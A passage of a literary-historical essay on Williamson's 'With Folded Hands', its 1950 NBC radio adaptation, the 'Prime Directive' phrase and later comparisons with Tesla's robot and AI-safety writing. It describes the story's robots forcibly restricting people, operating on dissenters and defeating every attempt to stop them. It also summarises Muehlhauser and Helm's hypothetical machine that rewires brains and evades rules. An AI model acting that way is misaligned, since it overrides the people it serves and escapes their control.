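- In "There Will Come Soft Rains", from a story by Ray Bradbury, an automated house goes on working after an atomic war has killed the family. The house does its job, but there is nobody left to do it for.
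- In "A Logic Named Joe", from a story by Murray Leinster, the trouble starts with a manufacturing accident in one home computer, Joe, which will even explain how to commit a crime. The rest of the network starts doing the same.

Joe comes closest to the humanoids, since it also causes trouble by being helpful. But Joe gives people too much of what they ask for, whereas the humanoids deny people things for their own good. Joe can also be unplugged. Williamson's machines have no defect and no criminal owner, and they never rebel against the rule their well-meaning inventor gave them. A listener who had learned from other plays to expect a malfunction would not have found one here.

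On Saturday 22 April, a week after the play, NBC also took up the subject in a 25-minute documentary called "Man and the Machine". According to the review in Variety (1950), the programme was about whether machines were still people's servants or had become their masters. Most of the discussion concerned the new giant calculators, including one at Harvard. The reviewer enjoyed it as an "intellectual parlor game". Peter Capell was in the cast, as he had been in Williamson's play.

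The documentary also suggests that radio was responding to a worry that people already had. Deseret News (2026) quotes Asimov as saying that the atomic bomb "made science fiction respectable", because after Hiroshima anyone could see that the genre's writers were not just dreamers. Williamson also traced his own story to the bomb. Radio gave such stories a much wider audience, but it did not have to create the interest in them.

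There is also little sign that the machines disturbed people. Keeler observes that the three Dimension X plays that drew the surviving complaints are less about technology than about fear of other people, human or alien. The letter writers objected to murderous children, supposed enemy propaganda and mockery of Christianity.

### The link with Astounding

Dimension X had a partnership with *Astounding*. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes regular promotion in both directions, with advertisements for the series in the magazine. Those advertisements reached people who already read science fiction, while a mention of the magazine on NBC could reach people who had never bought a copy. These new listeners are the ones who matter in judging whether radio spread the idea.

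The arrangement probably did little for "With Folded Hands", because the play aired a week after the series began and a monthly magazine needs its advertisements well in advance. One surviving advertisement is for a much later play, based on a Frank M. Robinson story of September 1951. *Astounding*'s main contribution to Williamson's play was the story itself. NBC could draw on years of robot stories that editors had already selected and readers had liked.

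### The story stayed in print

For a long time, anyone who missed the broadcast on 15 April 1950 had little chance of hearing the play. NBC did not repeat it, and the Michigan production came 24 years later. The printed story was much easier to find. Readers had Conklin's 1948 anthology, the 1949 novel and Silverberg's 1968 anthology. In 1973 the story appeared in the second volume of *The Science Fiction Hall of Fame*, after a vote had placed it among the best novellas up to 1965. Williamson published another novel about the humanoids, *The Humanoid Touch*, in 1980.

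The Hall of Fame volume is probably the most important of these. It presented the story as a classic, which helps a work get into libraries and courses, and the story was chosen as a piece of writing. The play may have led some listeners to look for the story in print. That would be a real contribution by radio, but it would have left hardly any evidence.

Later admirers mostly refer to the printed story. Publishers Weekly's review of the anthology *Robots Through the Ages* calls the "1947 story" the most chilling in the book. The Libertarian Futurist Society, which honours fiction about freedom, gave the novelette its 2018 Hall of Fame award for classic fiction. Stoddard's appreciation for the society, *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, presents it as part of a conversation in which science-fiction writers answer one another's stories, an exchange that took place in magazines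 and books.

*The Story Behind Jack Williamson's With Folded Hands*, an article on the website of the publisher Galaxy Press, mentions the NBC play in one sentence about the story's history, then recommends the magazine text or an e-book. In a comment below the article, Richard Centner, a retired army major, writes that he discussed the story with Williamson when Centner was a young radio reporter in New Mexico. He told Williamson that it was the most eloquent portrayal in science fiction of a tyranny with good intentions. Williamson "seemed shocked" and replied that the story was about the danger of misused technology.

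Centner was recalling a conversation from long before, and the reply does not fit well with the broader reading that Williamson accepted from McCaffery. It also describes the plot oddly, since nobody in the story misuses the humanoids. But Centner's reading is close to the one that appeals to libertarians. So for some of the story's admirers, the idea that spread was mainly about government, and the robots illustrated it.

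### From Williamson to Star Trek

The phrase "Prime Directive" has spread further than the story, though with a different meaning. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Prime Directive* credits Williamson with introducing the term to science fiction in July 1947. Poul Anderson used it in "The Live Coward" (*Astounding*, June 1956) for a secret rule that forbids the officers of an interstellar patrol to kill any intelligent being.

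The television series Star Trek first mentioned its Prime Directive in 1967, in the episode "The Return of the Archons". In a later episode, "Bread and Circuses", the rule is that a landing party must not reveal its identity or mission, interfere with a planet's social development, or mention space and other worlds. Star Trek's officers therefore have to leave people alone even when they could help, which is almost the reverse of Williamson's rule that the humanoids must intervene wherever people might come to harm.

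The principle of leaving other societies alone has a separate history from the phrase. It appears in Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937), where an advanced race hides from primitive worlds so that those worlds can keep their independence of mind. Star Trek could have taken the principle from one source and the name from another, or its writers could have come up with the name themselves. "Directive" was an ordinary word in armies and government offices, and "prime" is an obvious word for the most important one.

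Star Trek may have borrowed from Williamson, but this is undocumented. The encyclopedia lists the uses in order of appearance and does not claim that one came from another. Within Star Trek, the term is usually credited to the producer Gene L. Coon, but *Prime Directive*, an encyclopedia article archived in 2014, records a rival claim for Theodore Sturgeon, who used it in an unproduced script. A link to Williamson is more plausible if Sturgeon was the source, because Sturgeon was himself a science-fiction writer who contributed regularly to *Astounding* in the 1940s. Coon's papers could help settle the question. The American Heritage Center's *Gene L. Coon papers, 1956-1973* lists 28 boxes at the University of Wyoming, including material from the early seasons.

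The evidence that radio spread the idea is weak. The phrase appeared in the magazine three years before the broadcast, Anderson's story ran in the same magazine, and the surviving summaries don't establish that the actors said the phrase. A listener in 1950 could have remembered it and put it in a script 17 years later, but there is no evidence that anyone did.

### Silverberg and the Tesla robot

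Robert Silverberg made the most direct recent comparison between the humanoids and real machines in his essay "With Folded Hands…", published in the November/December 2024 issue of *Asimov's Science Fiction* (listed in the magazine's *Archives*). He called Williamson's work "probably the best story ever written about robots" and suggested that Optimus Generation 2, Tesla's human-shaped robot, was the humanoids made real, along with their worst drawbacks.

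Silverberg's anthology shows that he had known the printed story for decades, and he had also written about an overprotective robot in "The Iron Chancellor". He praises a story "written" about robots, and he did not need the radio play to discover it.

The comparison has become more topical since he made it. In March 2026 Deseret News reported, in an article about Asimov, that Tesla would stop building two of its cars to concentrate on Optimus. A company moving from cars to household robots would fit in Two Rivers. But the article also described an H1 robot from the Chinese company Unitree that appeared to attack its handlers when it malfunctioned, and another Unitree robot that lunged at a crowd. Those incidents are closer to "When the Machines Went Wild" than to Williamson's story, in which the humanoids protect people from injury by restricting what they can do.

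Optimus most resembles Williamson's humanoids in its body and sales pitch. Williamson's catastrophe, however, depends on a single controlling brain, a rule that nobody can change and machines that can defeat every attempt to stop them. A robot that its owner can switch off or return lacks the features that make the humanoids frightening.

### A similar argument without Williamson

Writers on AI safety have worked on problems very close to the story's, which can make it look as if the story influenced them. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, considered what would happen if a machine far more capable than people pursued a simple moral goal. Muehlhauser had earlier posted the chapter for comment as *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, 'The Singularity and Machine Ethics'*.

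They ask the reader to imagine an unstoppable genie that will enforce one set of moral principles for ever, with great precision and no common sense. If its goal were to satisfy human desires, altering people's brains might be easier than giving them what they want. People could then be perfectly satisfied while lying quietly on the ground. A rule against harming humans would not solve the problem, because "harm" is hard to define. If the rule were not one of the machine's goals, the machine would treat it as an obstacle and find a way round it.

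Sledge's operation is an obvious parallel, since the humanoids change his mind instead of answering his objection. But the imagined machine would rewire everyone because that is efficient, while the humanoids first work hard to keep people content, with new houses, free meals and violin lessons, and operate on those who remain unhappy or resist. Muehlhauser and Helm also want to avoid freezing moral progress at the moment someone writes values into a machine. Sledge did that when he made his commands permanent.

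Yet the chapter cites neither Williamson's story nor its radio version. Muehlhauser and Helm build their argument from moral philosophy, psychology and neuroscience. They do refer to fiction, mentioning Asimov's robot stories and citing a Terry Pratchett novel for a golem that polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper. One chapter can't represent a whole field, but it shows that researchers could reach the humanoids' problem without starting from Williamson.

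Its closest connection with science fiction about servants is a footnote quoting the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1984 afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*. Minsky warns that the more freedom we leave our servants to choose their methods, the more we expose ourselves to accidents. He was writing for science-fiction readers and could well have known Williamson's story, but the quoted passage doesn't mention it.
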